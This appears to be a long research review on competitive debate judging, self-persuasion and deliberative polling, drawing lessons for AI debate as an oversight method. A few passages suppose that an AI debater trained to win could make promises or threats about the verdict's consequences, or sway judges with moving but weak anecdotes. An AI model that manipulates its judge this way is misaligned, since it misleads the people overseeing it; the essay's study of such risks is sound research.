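The difference matters because a moral conclusion doesn't follow from facts alone. In one of Barnes's examples, an argument against euthanasia, the facts that euthanasia is intentional and kills an innocent person don't by themselves establish whether it is wrong. The argument also needs a principle, such as that intentionally killing an innocent human being is always wrong, which an opponent can attack with a counterexample. The word "justice" alone can't connect the facts to the conclusion, and a debater who offers nothing else may never state the principle the case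 depends on.

Barnes also objects that two good arguments for the same side may rest on different principles, so a debater with one value and one criterion may have to drop one of the arguments. He adds that naming values can hide the real disagreement, which is often between someone who judges actions by their consequences and someone who thinks certain actions are wrong whatever the consequences. He also points out that value premises and criteria have no standing in wider scholarship. None of the famous theorists whom debaters quote uses them, and he found it hard to get former debaters to stop using them in their college essays.

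This last point is weaker than his point about logic, because a debater has to give a stranger a way to decide within 40 minutes, while philosophers write for colleagues who can reread an argument. But debaters can meet the logical objection by stating their criteria as sentences. Halvorson and Koshy say that a criterion that is only a concept is usually a badly written rule.

In one reprinted debate case, a student argued against letting governments seize private property to promote private business. Her criterion was equal treatment, which she explained as a rule that governments must not disproportionately harm one group to benefit another group or society as a whole. An opponent could ask whether this rule would also forbid a tax that fell mainly on the rich. AI debaters should have to state their principles this fully, so that opponents can test them on other cases.

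Barnes asked the league to stop recommending the framework, not to ban it. The association's current ballot defines values but does not mention a value premise or a criterion.

### Winning the round and being right

A Lincoln-Douglas judge decides who argued better in the round, not which value is correct. If every ballot correctly settled a resolution, the same side would win every round on that resolution. Stoa, a debate league, has judges complete the sentence "In my opinion, this debate was won by" on its *Lincoln Douglas Value Debate* ballot, and they can give both debaters a loss. In Texas, the University Interscholastic League's *Judging Lincoln-Douglas Debate* includes presentation among the grounds for a decision, so a better speaker could win with a slightly worse argument.

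Barnes wanted to connect winning more closely to the truth of the resolution. When he was a student, he and a friend noticed a ballot whose only question was who had done the better debating. Under a literal reading, someone could have won a debate on the seizure of property with a brilliant speech about selling Alaska back to Russia. Barnes proposed that judges imagine starting with no beliefs about the resolution and ask whether the round would have made them more likely to believe it true or false.

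Barnes's test excludes arguments about the consequences of the judge's vote. A debater might claim that voting for the opponent would strengthen an oppressive government, but this has no bearing on whether the resolution is true. He compares the judge to a Super Bowl referee, who should ignore one team's promise to give its profits to starving children. Judges of AI debates would need a similar rule, since a debater trained to win might learn to make promises or threats about what will follow the verdict.

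Even under Barnes's test, a judge can vote for a side and still believe it is wrong. Suppose a judge starts out 80 per cent confident (odds of four to one) that the town should lower its speed limit, and the arguments in the round favour keeping the present limit by two to one. A judge with no prior view would now think the present limit was probably right, so the ballot should go to the debater who defended it. The actual judge's odds fall only to two to one, so this judge is still 67 per cent confident that the town should lower the limit.

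AI debate can conflate these two questions, because the judge's verdict may serve both as the debaters' reward and as the answer to the question. Ignoring prior beliefs makes sense when setting the reward, since otherwise a debater could win by being assigned the side the judge already favoured. It makes less sense when deciding the answer, since a judge with good reasons to think torture is wrong shouldn't abandon that view because its defender debated badly.

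Researchers studying AI debate could ask the judge to name the winner of the round and then, separately, to say which answer now seems right and how confident they are. Lincoln-Douglas ballots already separate the decision from the points that judges award each debater, and the national ballot has a box for a win by the debater with fewer points. Barnes dislikes such results because he thinks points should measure how well someone debated overall.

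Having debaters switch sides would also help show whether they won because of their skill or the side they argued. Suppose two AI systems debate the speed limit twice before similar judges, switching sides for the second debate. If the same system wins both times, it is probably the better debater, and the results provide little evidence about what the limit should be. If the case for a lower limit wins both times, the debaters' relative skill is a less likely explanation, but that case could still have won because it is easier to argue persuasively or because of the judges' prior views.

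## What competitive debate does to debaters and judges

Debaters who argue both sides of a resolution may not stay detached from either, because arguing for a position tends to make people believe it, even when they know it was assigned to them at random. Researchers call this effect self-persuasion and have found it in laboratory experiments since the 1950s.

### Belief in an assigned side

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, looked for the effect among 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two of them online. Two teams of two proposed each motion and two opposed it. A random draw gave each team its side, and the debaters then had fifteen minutes to prepare without researching the topic. The draw should have made the two sides alike on average, so a systematic difference in their beliefs after preparation must come from the sides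 they were given.

One motion regretted the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35 per cent of British people in a survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK, a result that would help the proposition. They also estimated the chance that proposition teams would come first in at least half of the other debates on the motion. Excluding their own debate meant the question measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. Finally, they divided as much as €10 of the researchers' money between a neutral charity and one that campaigned for free movement.

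Debaters could win a cash prize for accurate estimates. If a debater reported a probability *r*, the chance of winning was 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the statement was true and 1 − *r*² if it was false. A debater who thought a statement was 70 per cent likely to be true and reported 70 per cent would have a 91 per cent chance of winning if it was true and 51 per cent if it was false, or 79 per cent overall. Reporting 90 per cent instead would cut the overall chance to 75 per cent, so debaters who exaggerated out of loyalty to their side would reduce their expected winnings.

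Proposition and opposition debaters had the same factual beliefs at the start of the tournament, before anyone had a side. The table shows the gap between the two groups after that.

| | After preparing | After debating |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the proposition (percentage points) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the proposition's case (percentage points) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Support for the proposition's charity (steps on a nine-point scale) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

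All of these gaps are statistically significant except the charity gap after preparation. The second confidence figure comes only from the online tournaments, where the gap was 6.9 points before the debate. The gaps in factual belief and confidence after preparation were about a quarter of a standard deviation. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the average effect across their three measures was about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies. Those studies may have used more divisive topics or been published because their effects were large.

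None of the three measures recorded whether debaters thought the motion was right. The charity choice comes closest to a moral judgment, and the assigned side affected it least. The two tournaments held in person showed a significant gap of 0.28 steps even before the debate, but the online ones showed none, and the researchers suspect that debaters rushed the question there. The effect on confidence was larger, but confidence is a prediction about who will win, and a debater could expect a case to win and still think it was wrong. The study is therefore good evidence that an assigned side distorts beliefs about facts and about the strength of a case, but weaker evidence that it changes people's values.

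### An hour of opposing arguments

The debates lasted about an hour, and the debaters learned from them. After debating at the online tournaments, they could list an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side, up from 2.8. But none of the three gaps changed significantly. If debating had halved the gap in factual beliefs, the study would have had a 79 per cent chance of detecting the change, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. When the researchers repeated the factual questions on the second day of the online tournaments, the gap was still 80 per cent as large as it had been just after the debates.

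Disagreement between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters, however, seems to have shrunk. Before the debates, those whose politics matched the proposition were 4.6 points more inclined to believe facts that helped it, and gave the charity linked to it 0.38 steps more support. Afterwards the gaps were 1.4 points and 0.08 steps. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that hearing both sides can bring people's views closer together when they aren't being asked to defend them. Schwardmann and colleagues point out that the debate kept reinforcing the assigned sides, while many debaters were arguing against their own politics.

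Larger rewards for accuracy made no clear difference. At the online tournaments, the prize for each estimate was randomly set at €5 or €50. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. I think the larger prize did little to correct the factual beliefs, but it's unclear whether it made debaters more realistic about their case.

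### Arguing with bias and judging without it

A theory from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber would explain much of this. They argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people, not for working things out alone. People are therefore lazy and biased when they produce arguments, but more demanding when they evaluate someone else's. On this view, debaters' bias does little harm as long as other people check what they say.

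The first half of the theory fits the tournaments well. After fifteen minutes, debaters had thought of, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14 per cent of the shift in factual beliefs, 44 per cent of the shift in confidence and 58 per cent of the shift in charity choices. The debaters apparently did not take into account that they had mostly been looking for arguments on one side.

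This evidence supports the second half of the theory less well, because the debaters listened to their opponents for an hour without moving closer together on the motion. Mercier and Sperber could reply that people trying to win aren't evaluating anything, and that the theory should be tested on listeners with no side to defend.

The judges at the online tournaments, who had no side to argue, answered the same factual questions as the debaters. Their answers would have won the prize 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent for the debaters. They also predicted the debaters' bias but overestimated it, expecting a gap in factual beliefs of 10.5 points when the actual gap was 7.8. This shows an advantage in not having a side, but not that judges are good at evaluating arguments, since they gave these answers before hearing the debate.

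If an AI debater persuades itself as people do, its confidence in its answer is poor evidence for that answer, even if the confidence is sincere. Researchers could test for self-persuasion by asking a model for the same factual estimates before and after assigning it a side, in a setting where the judge won't see the replies. Self-persuasion might also help a debater win. Human debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side received slightly higher scores, although the difference was only marginally significant. Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models.

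### How reliable debate judges are

Debating tournaments produce thousands of verdicts, but these show little about whether judges would agree independently. *Words Matter?* (Nguyễn, 2021) describes how panels work at the European and world university championships. Each judge privately ranks the four teams, and the panel then discusses the rankings and tries to reach a unanimous decision. If time runs out, the majority decides, and the chair can break a tie. By the time the panel reaches a verdict, the judges have influenced one another. The private rankings would be a good test of consistency, but published figures on how often they match are hard to find.

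The evidence on which side wins is better. At the 2023 world championship, teams scored three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last, so evenly matched sides would each average 1.5 points per team. Over nine preliminary rounds of 64 debates each, the proposing side averaged 1.40 and the opposing side 1.60, according to WUDC 2023's *Motion Statistics*.

The gap varied widely between motions. Proposing teams averaged 1.57 on whether housing policy should favour renters over home owners, but only 1.08 on whether friendlier ties with China were in Taiwan's interests. An average that low over 64 debates would almost never occur if every team had an equal chance of each place. Differences in skill are unlikely to explain it with so many teams on each side, but the opposing case may have been easier to argue without being better.

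Speaking order may matter too, but not always in the same direction. The two teams that opened each debate at the 2023 championship averaged 1.61 points, against 1.39 for the two that followed, perhaps because the later teams had to find something new to say. In other formats, speaking last seems to help. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) examined written debates on the website debate.org, where users voted for the winner. The side arguing against the claim won 63 per cent of three-round debates, 55 per cent of four-round debates and 62 per cent of five-round debates, probably because it often spoke last. But if that side usually spoke last, we can't tell from these figures whether its position or the speaking order gave it the advantage.

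### Who is speaking

Women receive lower scores than men in competitive debate, though a debater's gender shouldn't affect the verdict. In the Monash Debating Review (2013), Emma Pierson analysed 35,062 speaker scores from 14 European and world championships and found that men scored 1.2 points higher per round on average. Experience explained part of the difference, since men had attended more tournaments and each extra year was worth about 1.8 points. Among seventeen judges who worked at both 2013 championships, those who scored men higher relative to women at one tended to do so at the other. This suggests that some judges have a stable preference, though the sample is small.

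High-school Lincoln-Douglas debate has a similar gender gap. Victory Briefs' *New Evidence on Gender Disparities in Competitive High School Lincoln-Douglas Debate* covers 89 tournaments between 2011 and 2016, in which girls were about 4 percentage points less likely than boys to win a preliminary round. The gap was 5.7 points in the first two rounds, when pairings are random, and about half that in later rounds, when tournaments match debaters with similar records. Matching can hide bias because a girl who loses an early round to a judge's prejudice then meets weaker opponents, and her wins against them make her overall record look normal.

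Adding female judges doesn't seem to solve the problem. Girls in Lincoln-Douglas debate did no better in front of female judges. Nguyễn studied 39,168 speech scores from 4,896 university panels and found that panels with a female chair gave lower scores to both men and women, while the gender of the other judges made no difference. Accomplished male chairs gave higher scores than other chairs, but the increase was smaller for women.

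Nguyễn also compared transcripts of 1,517 speeches. Women's speeches scored 0.16 standard deviations lower than men's and contained slightly more hedges and fillers, such as "somewhat" and "um". She found no robust evidence that judges penalised women more than men for speaking in particular ways, and attributes the gap in scores mainly to the speeches themselves. But she acknowledges that judging standards may have evolved to reward the way men tend to speak. Fluency may be a fair reason to score a speaker higher, but it has no bearing on the question being debated, such as whether a town should lower its speed limit.

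Judges may also favour teams from their own region. In the same issue of the Monash Debating Review, Kate Falkenstein studied early knockout rounds at two world championships, where two of the four teams in each debate advance. When one team had at least two judges from its region on the panel and another had none, the first advanced 64 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. An analysis that accounted for the teams' earlier results still found an effect, so the gap may not be due only to strong regions producing both good teams and good judges. When one team had two experienced judges from its region and another had one, they did equally well. Falkenstein suggests that each team needs a judge who understands its style and will argue its case in the panel's discussion. Her samples were small, sometimes only a few dozen teams, so the percentages are rough.

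There is less evidence on political bias and reputation. *The "dirty slate"*, a study of parliamentary debates, found signs of political bias in both tournament results and surveys. Judges on the debating circuit often know which teams have won before, and this could easily affect how they judge a speech. AI debate can avoid this problem by concealing which model is speaking, and a written transcript also removes the influence of voice and appearance. The judge's political views can still affect the decision, especially when the question is about values.

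### Counting changed minds in an audience

In public debates, ordinary listeners vote on the question. At Intelligence Squared, a series of staged debates, they vote before and after, and the side whose share of the vote rises by more percentage points wins. The totals can hide how individual listeners changed their votes, so they may not measure persuasion directly. *Winning a Debate*, by dylanpotteroconnell, gives an example in which the audience starts at 20 per cent in favour, 60 per cent against and 20 per cent undecided, and ends at 30, 40 and 30. The side in favour wins decisively because it gained ten points while its opponents lost twenty.

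Different changes of mind could have produced those totals. Out of every hundred people, ten opponents might have switched sides while ten other opponents became undecided. Or ten undecided people might have decided in favour while twenty opponents became undecided, so nobody switched sides. Only a record of how each person voted both times would show which happened. The scoring also favours whichever side starts with less support, because a side that begins with 80 per cent of the audience can gain at most twenty percentage points.

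The audience isn't a random sample either. People often attend because they already care about the subject or admire one of the speakers, so their reactions may be a poor guide to the wider public's. Audience members can also manipulate the result. If 25 of one side's supporters in an audience of 500 first say they are undecided and then vote honestly at the end, their side gains five percentage points without persuading anyone.

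Researchers could fix some of this by recruiting listeners at random, tracking each person's answers and not telling them how the winner is chosen. But a second vote taken minutes after the last speech still wouldn't show whether the new opinions would last.

### Training in argument and moral judgment

The best evidence that debating improves people's thinking comes from Boston's public schools. In *Interscholastic Policy Debate Promotes Critical Thinking and College-going*, Schueler and Larned studied policy debate, in which pairs of students research one public policy topic for a year. Their records covered ten years and 3,515 students who had debated at some point. They describe the results in Education Next's *Resolved*.

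Students who join a debate team tend to be better readers already, so Schueler and Larned compared each student's test scores in years with and without debate. Reading scores were 0.13 standard deviations higher in debating years, about two-thirds of a normal year's progress. The gain was larger on questions that required analysis, such as finding the evidence for a claim, than on grammar and vocabulary (0.10 versus 0.06 standard deviations). The students who started as the weakest readers gained the most.

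Debaters' maths scores hardly changed, which makes it less likely that they joined the team in a year when they were working harder at everything, which would have raised their scores without any help from debate. The evidence on later education is weaker because it compares debaters with similar students at schools that had no team, and the debaters had chosen to join and may have been more ambitious. Within five years, 80 per cent of debaters had graduated from high school, compared with 68 per cent of the others.

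These gains are in reading and analysis, and a student can get much better at finding the evidence for a claim without getting better at judging what is fair. Schueler and Larned didn't measure whether debaters improved at seeing other people's point of view or at telling fact from opinion, and they recommend that future studies do so. Steiner and Panetta (2021) defend policy debate against the charge that it rewards biased reasoning, arguing that it encourages empathy and self-reflection as well as critical thinking. That may be true, but higher reading scores can't confirm that debaters become more empathetic or self-reflective.

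Self-persuasion is a more relevant test, because someone with good judgment shouldn't find a case stronger just because they were randomly assigned to argue it. In the tournament study, debaters with above-average experience had a gap in factual beliefs of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the rest. Practice may have reduced the gap, or people less prone to self-persuasion may be more likely to keep debating. But experienced debaters still overrated the case they were assigned, and the gap in confidence was about 6 points in both groups.

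## Deliberative polling and America in One Room

A deliberative poll recruits people at random and records each person's opinions before and after they deliberate, which avoids two weaknesses of audience votes at staged debates. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the method to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study it and discuss it with those who disagree.

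### How a deliberative poll works

The organisers draw a stratified random sample, which keeps the main groups in the population in proportion. Participants answer a survey before seeing any material. They then receive a briefing, checked by advisers with opposing views, that gives arguments for and against each proposal. They meet, usually over a long weekend, in small groups assigned at random. Each group has a moderator who raises arguments from the briefing and must not hint at a personal view. The groups also agree on questions for panels of experts with competing views. At the end, participants answer the original survey again in confidence.

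A control group answers both surveys at about the same times but doesn't read the briefing or join the discussions. If its opinions change too, the cause may be something in the news or answering the same questions twice, so the researchers subtract that change from the change in the participants' opinions.

Unlike jurors, the participants don't have to reach a verdict, and nobody asks for a show of hands. They therefore aren't under the pressure the punitive damages juries faced to settle on one figure, though they still hear what others in their group think.

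Researchers could test AI debate on value questions by running two deliberative polls on the same subject, one with human experts on the panel and the other with two AI debaters, and comparing how opinions changed.

### Five hundred voters in Dallas

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. Of the 526 registered voters who came, 523 stayed to the end, and another 844 formed the control group. The participants met in groups of about 13 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

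Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. A proposal qualified only if at least 15 per cent of Democrats were at one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans were at the other. Most members of each party who took a position also had to be on the same side as their party's extreme group.

The researchers counted the parties as depolarized on a proposal if their average ratings moved closer together or ended on the same side of the midpoint. The second condition is lenient enough to include cases where the parties moved further apart. If Republicans moved from 4 to 6 and Democrats from 6 to 9, the gap would grow from two points to three, but the parties would still count as depolarized because both averages ended above the midpoint.

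The parties' averages moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 19, the gap shrank by a statistically significant amount or the parties ended on the same side. The table gives average ratings for some of the largest and smallest changes.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
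| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Repeal the estate tax | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Republican support fell from 79 to 40 per cent for making undocumented immigrants go home first, while Democratic opposition rose from 63 to 78 per cent. Support for the bonds for newborns fell from 62 to 21 per cent among Democrats and from 15 to 5 per cent among Republicans. On both proposals the parties moved in the same direction rather than towards each other, with Republicans moving further on immigration. Views on the estate tax hardly changed. The parties ended slightly further apart on the Green New Deal, but the change was not significant.

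People also felt warmer towards the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19.5 to 32.6, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20.2 to 34.6. The control group's ratings fell by less than a point. Those who had given the most extreme answers on policy warmed the most. The ten most extreme Republicans went from an average of 5 to 29, though that is a tiny group, and someone who starts at 5 has far more room to go up than down.

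Fishkin and colleagues think partisans had mostly heard one side's arguments before the event, and that people reason more carefully when they expect to explain themselves to others. They attribute the warmer feelings to contact between equals who shared the task of writing questions for the experts. The debaters in the self-persuasion study also heard an hour of opposing arguments, but they were trying to win and moved no closer together on the motion. The contrast suggests that people's goals while they listen matter a great deal, although the two events differed in many other ways.

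### What lasted

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months after the event (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). They averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Over the weekend, participants had moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four issues. By July they had moved much of the way back, and a comparison with the control group showed no clear lasting effect. They had also become less warm toward the other party.

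The researchers reply that a consultation aims to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, so later fading doesn't undermine it. This is reasonable if a town council wants advice for a vote next week. But the researchers assume that people later forgot good reasons. The influence of an unusual weekend may instead have worn off, and we can't tell from the surveys which happened.

The participants' voting plans differed much more from the control group's. In October 2020, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. The researchers attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their opinions were worth hearing. Ten months after the event, they were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress.

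I doubt that the weekend caused most of the 24-point difference. Fishkin and colleagues estimate that the leftward shift in Dallas made participants about 2 percentage points more likely to vote for Biden, or 6 points among people with scores between 3 and 5. Even if all the extra votes came from Trump, a 2-point increase would add only 4 points to Biden's lead. They also built a model from the control group's votes and used it to predict participants' votes from their answers before the event. The predictions were close for most people and wrong mainly for those with scores between 3 and 5, so part of the difference may have existed before anyone arrived in Dallas.

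Changes in opinion lasted better after a 2023 event in which more than 500 people deliberated online about voting and elections. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up study covers the same people three months later. Support for letting people with felony convictions vote after leaving prison rose from 50 to 65 per cent during the event and was 58 per cent at the follow-up. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility rose from 49 to 72 per cent, then fell to 59 per cent.

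The better result may be due to the topic or to the shorter gap of three months instead of ten. The lab's summary covers only policy proposals on which the change was still significant after three months, so it doesn't show how many other changes disappeared.

### New facts or new values

People can change their minds about a policy because they learn about its effects or because they start to care about different things. The 2023 survey includes statements about policy effects and statements about what people care about. These are the percentages of Republicans who agreed with each statement.

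| Statement | Before | After | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens should be able to register to vote online | 30 | 48 | 38 |
| More opportunities to register mean more opportunities for fraud | 57 | 41 | 49 |
| Everyone who wants to vote should be able to | 72 | 90 | 81 |

The second statement is mainly about fact and the third about value. Agreement with both changed by about as much as support for online registration did, and about half of each change remained three months later. Republicans may have accepted online registration because they worried less about fraud, because they cared more about access, or both. The totals don't show which, so researchers would need to check whether the people who stopped worrying about fraud also changed their minds about registration. Even if they did, some might have accepted online registration first and adjusted their view of fraud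 to match.

The value statement is also too easy to agree with. Someone can want every willing citizen to vote and still think preventing fraud justifies some inconvenience. A better item would make people choose between the two aims, for example by asking how many eligible voters it is acceptable to turn away to stop one fraudulent vote.

Some opinions in Dallas seem to have changed mostly because people learned facts. Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82 to 59 per cent after people from different parts of the country raised the problem of setting one figure for the whole country. A Democrat who cared as much as ever about low-paid workers could decide that $15 was too high for towns where wages and prices are low. Changes on immigration are harder to classify. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, whose experiences came up in the discussions. Hearing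 about a neighbour's family might teach someone what forced return involves, or lead them to give that family's interests more weight.

A conditional question could help separate changes in values from changes in factual beliefs. Suppose a woman rates online registration at 3 before the event and 7 afterwards. Both times, researchers also ask how she would rate it if she knew it caused no extra fraud. If she answers 8 each time, her values probably haven't changed and she has become less worried about fraud. If her answer to this question rises from 4 to 8, she has probably come to value easier registration more. In an AI debate about a speed limit, researchers could ask the judge the same kind of question, with the number of injuries fixed.

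### When like-minded people talk

An experiment in Colorado had the opposite result. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007, *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*) brought together 63 citizens from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. People met in groups from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Views within each group also became more alike. People gave more extreme views after the discussion even when they answered anonymously, so confidential surveys are probably not enough to prevent polarization.

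This is the group polarization that appeared in the mock juries' ratings. Participants in Dallas sat with people from both parties, but they also had balanced briefings, trained moderators and experts to question, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from mixing the groups. An experiment that gave like-minded groups the same briefings and moderators would help answer that.

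In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for three kinds of group influence in 21 deliberative polls. Homogenization means a group's opinions become less spread out. Polarization means the group's average moves towards whichever end of the scale it started closer to. Domination means the average moves towards the initial views of the group's more advantaged members (men, the better educated or the better off).

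They put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a group's average falls from 0.60 to 0.55 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Homogenization is the fall in the standard deviation, 0.05. The average began above the midpoint and moved towards it, so polarization is −0.05. If the men in the group began with an average of 0.70, the group's average also moved away from theirs, so domination by men is −0.05 too.

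Across 2,601 group-issue combinations, Luskin and colleagues found no strong or routine tendency in any of the three directions. Opinions became very slightly more alike, and averages moved very slightly towards the midpoint and away from the advantaged members' views. Siu, one of the researchers behind the Dallas event, likewise reports that participants with more skill or status don't gain more influence when deliberation has enough structure.

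This is good evidence that discussion doesn't inevitably polarize people, but a particular group could still polarize even when the average is near zero. If half the groups polarized and half moderated by the same amount, the average would be zero, yet a town that convened only one group would have an even chance of that group polarizing.

In their study of 21 polls, Luskin and colleagues also define polarization differently from the researchers in Dallas. After discussing the trade agreement, both parties supported it, which counted as depolarization in the Dallas study. If the group had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, its average support would have risen from 5.7 to 7.4 out of 10. Luskin and colleagues would count a group that moved this way as polarized. Neither definition is wrong, but a claim that deliberation reduces polarization means little unless we know which definition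 the speaker is using.

### Who changed places with whom

Both measures miss changes in the order of individuals' ratings. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara rate a proposal at 2, 5 and 8, and later at 4, 5 and 6. Their order hasn't changed, as might happen if Ann and Cara had simply drifted towards the middle. If Ann had instead ended at 5 and Ben at 4, the overall spread would be the same, but Ann would have overtaken Ben.

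Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) call this reshuffling "opinion mixing" in *Beyond Polarization*. They measure it with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of people who keep their order minus the share who reverse it. Tau is 1 in the first case. In the second, two of the three pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is one-third.

They applied this to two online deliberative polls that Stanford researchers ran with the technology company Meta. The 2022 poll, on behaviour in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, and the 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529. Tau was lower among participants than in the control group on 97 per cent of the questions in the first poll and 93 per cent in the second.

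The effect was consistent but small. In 2022 the median tau was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group, who answered twice without deliberating. So about 62 per cent of pairs kept their order among participants, compared with 65 per cent in the control group. Most of the reshuffling therefore happens without any discussion. More reshuffling isn't necessarily a good sign, because a confusing discussion would also reshuffle opinions.

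Deliberation also increased disagreement on some questions. In the 2022 poll, participants' opinions became more spread out on 28 of 71 questions, compared with two in the control group. People who know an issue better may disagree about it more, so agreement is a poor measure of how well a discussion went.

Goyal and colleagues then looked at what people said at a third event, which had 617 participants in 116 groups and no control group. A language model rated 6,232 statements for how far they supported the proposal, how well the speaker justified the point and how new it was. Opinion shifted towards the side that more of the statements supported, and the link was stronger in groups whose speakers justified their points better. Novelty made no clear difference. The pattern also held for people who had said nothing about the proposal themselves, the participants most like the judge of an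 AI debate.

This doesn't show that people respond to good reasons, because the model rated justification by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point", and a moving anecdote can support a bad argument. An AI debater rewarded for winning could learn to produce many such anecdotes. Goyal and colleagues also caution that their analysis doesn't establish cause. The briefing might have changed people's opinions before they spoke, and their supportive statements would then be a result of that change.

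### Doubts about the evidence

Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, reports that 2,741 people in the randomly chosen treatment group completed the first survey. The 526 who took part in Dallas, about 19 per cent of them, came from those willing to attend. People in the control group only had to fill in a second survey, and 77 per cent did. Although people were assigned to the groups at random, the final comparison is therefore between people who gave up a weekend to discuss politics and people who may not have been willing to.

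Fishkin and colleagues found that the two groups began with almost identical views of people who strongly disagreed with them, and did equally well on five of seven questions about politics. These similarities make a large difference in open-mindedness less likely, but they don't rule out unmeasured differences. It would be cleaner to ask everyone whether they were willing to attend, then invite a random selection of those who said yes.

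Participants may also have told the organisers what they thought the organisers wanted to hear. Confidential answers reduce pressure from the group, but people may still want to please the researchers, especially after a free trip and a pleasant weekend. More than 90 per cent strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence them, but people who wanted to please the organisers would also have given that answer. The changes on policy are harder to explain this way, because people moved left on some issues and right on others. The warmer feelings towards the other party are more doubtful, because participants could guess that the organisers hoped for them. Researchers could test whether those feelings were sincere by seeing if participants would give money to a charity that the other party favours, similar to the behavioural test in the debating study.

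Even a sincere and lasting change of opinion may not be an improvement. An American abolitionist who moved towards the midpoint on slavery in 1850 would have become more moderate but also more wrong, although Lindell notes that people normally treat moderation as the desirable outcome of deliberation. Luskin and colleagues don't equate change with improvement. Like Irving and Askell, they define the ideal opinion as the one a person would hold with unlimited information and thought, which nobody can observe. Their results are therefore evidence against some of the ways discussion might distort opinion, but can't show that people moved closer to the ideal.

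Much of this evidence comes from people who developed or work with the method. Fishkin co-wrote both studies of the Dallas event and the study of 21 polls, and the foundation that paid for the Dallas research also helped to organise the event. Most of the researchers who studied opinion mixing are at Stanford, as Fishkin is. As with Exxon's money, this doesn't make the findings false, and the Dallas researchers have published their data so others can check the calculations. But published data can't show what would have happened with different briefings, moderators or survey questions. The best check would be a deliberative poll on the same issues run by a team with no stake in the method.

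## Balanced briefing materials and competing-expert panels

People at a deliberative poll get many of their arguments from a briefing and a panel of experts, and the organisers choose both. If the organisers leave out a good argument, the participants may never hear it. In an AI debate, each debater chooses the arguments for its own side. To compare the two, we need to know how organisers try to be fair, and how much the briefing and the experts change people's minds.

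### How organisers prepare a briefing

In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) describe how they prepared the briefing for a deliberative poll they ran in Tanzania in 2015 on what to do with newly discovered natural gas. With a Tanzanian think tank, they brought experts and political leaders together for several rounds of discussion to draw up a list of policy questions. The briefing was a half-hour video on the pros and cons of various options. Researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders, government agencies and politicians from all three major parties commented on the script and approved it.

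These advisers are well placed to catch a slanted sentence, but they may not notice that a question is missing. The Tanzanian list included paying some of the gas revenue directly to households, an idea that both main opposition parties supported in some form. An idea with no party or economist behind it would probably have had less chance of being included.

Even a short briefing entry involves choices that can favour one side. Suppose a town's briefing on its speed limit gives one argument for a lower limit, that it would prevent about two serious injuries a year, and one against, that it would add four minutes to every bus journey. Each side gets one sentence and one accurate figure, but the injury figure covers the whole town for a year, while the delay figure covers one passenger on one trip. In a town of 20,000 people, two injuries a year is an annual risk of one in 10,000 for each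 resident, while someone who takes the bus 400 times a year would lose about 27 hours. Presented this way, the same facts make the delay look much more important, so a careful committee would print both versions.

### Choosing and questioning the experts

The panels can include officials and advocates as well as policy experts. Panelists answer questions from the small groups, so they may not get a chance to correct a rival's exaggeration unless someone asks about it. AI debaters answer each other directly, but the judge may not be able to ask them anything.

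Participants may distrust the panel if the organiser wants a particular result. Equality by Lot's *Testimonies of bias by members of the 2016 SA Nuclear Waste Jury* (2018) relays complaints about a citizens' jury that South Australia's government set up to consider a nuclear waste plan it was promoting. One juror learned a lot about the nuclear fuel cycle, but said the plan's supporters pushed so hard that the jury became suspicious. The juror came away deeply distrustful of the nuclear industry.

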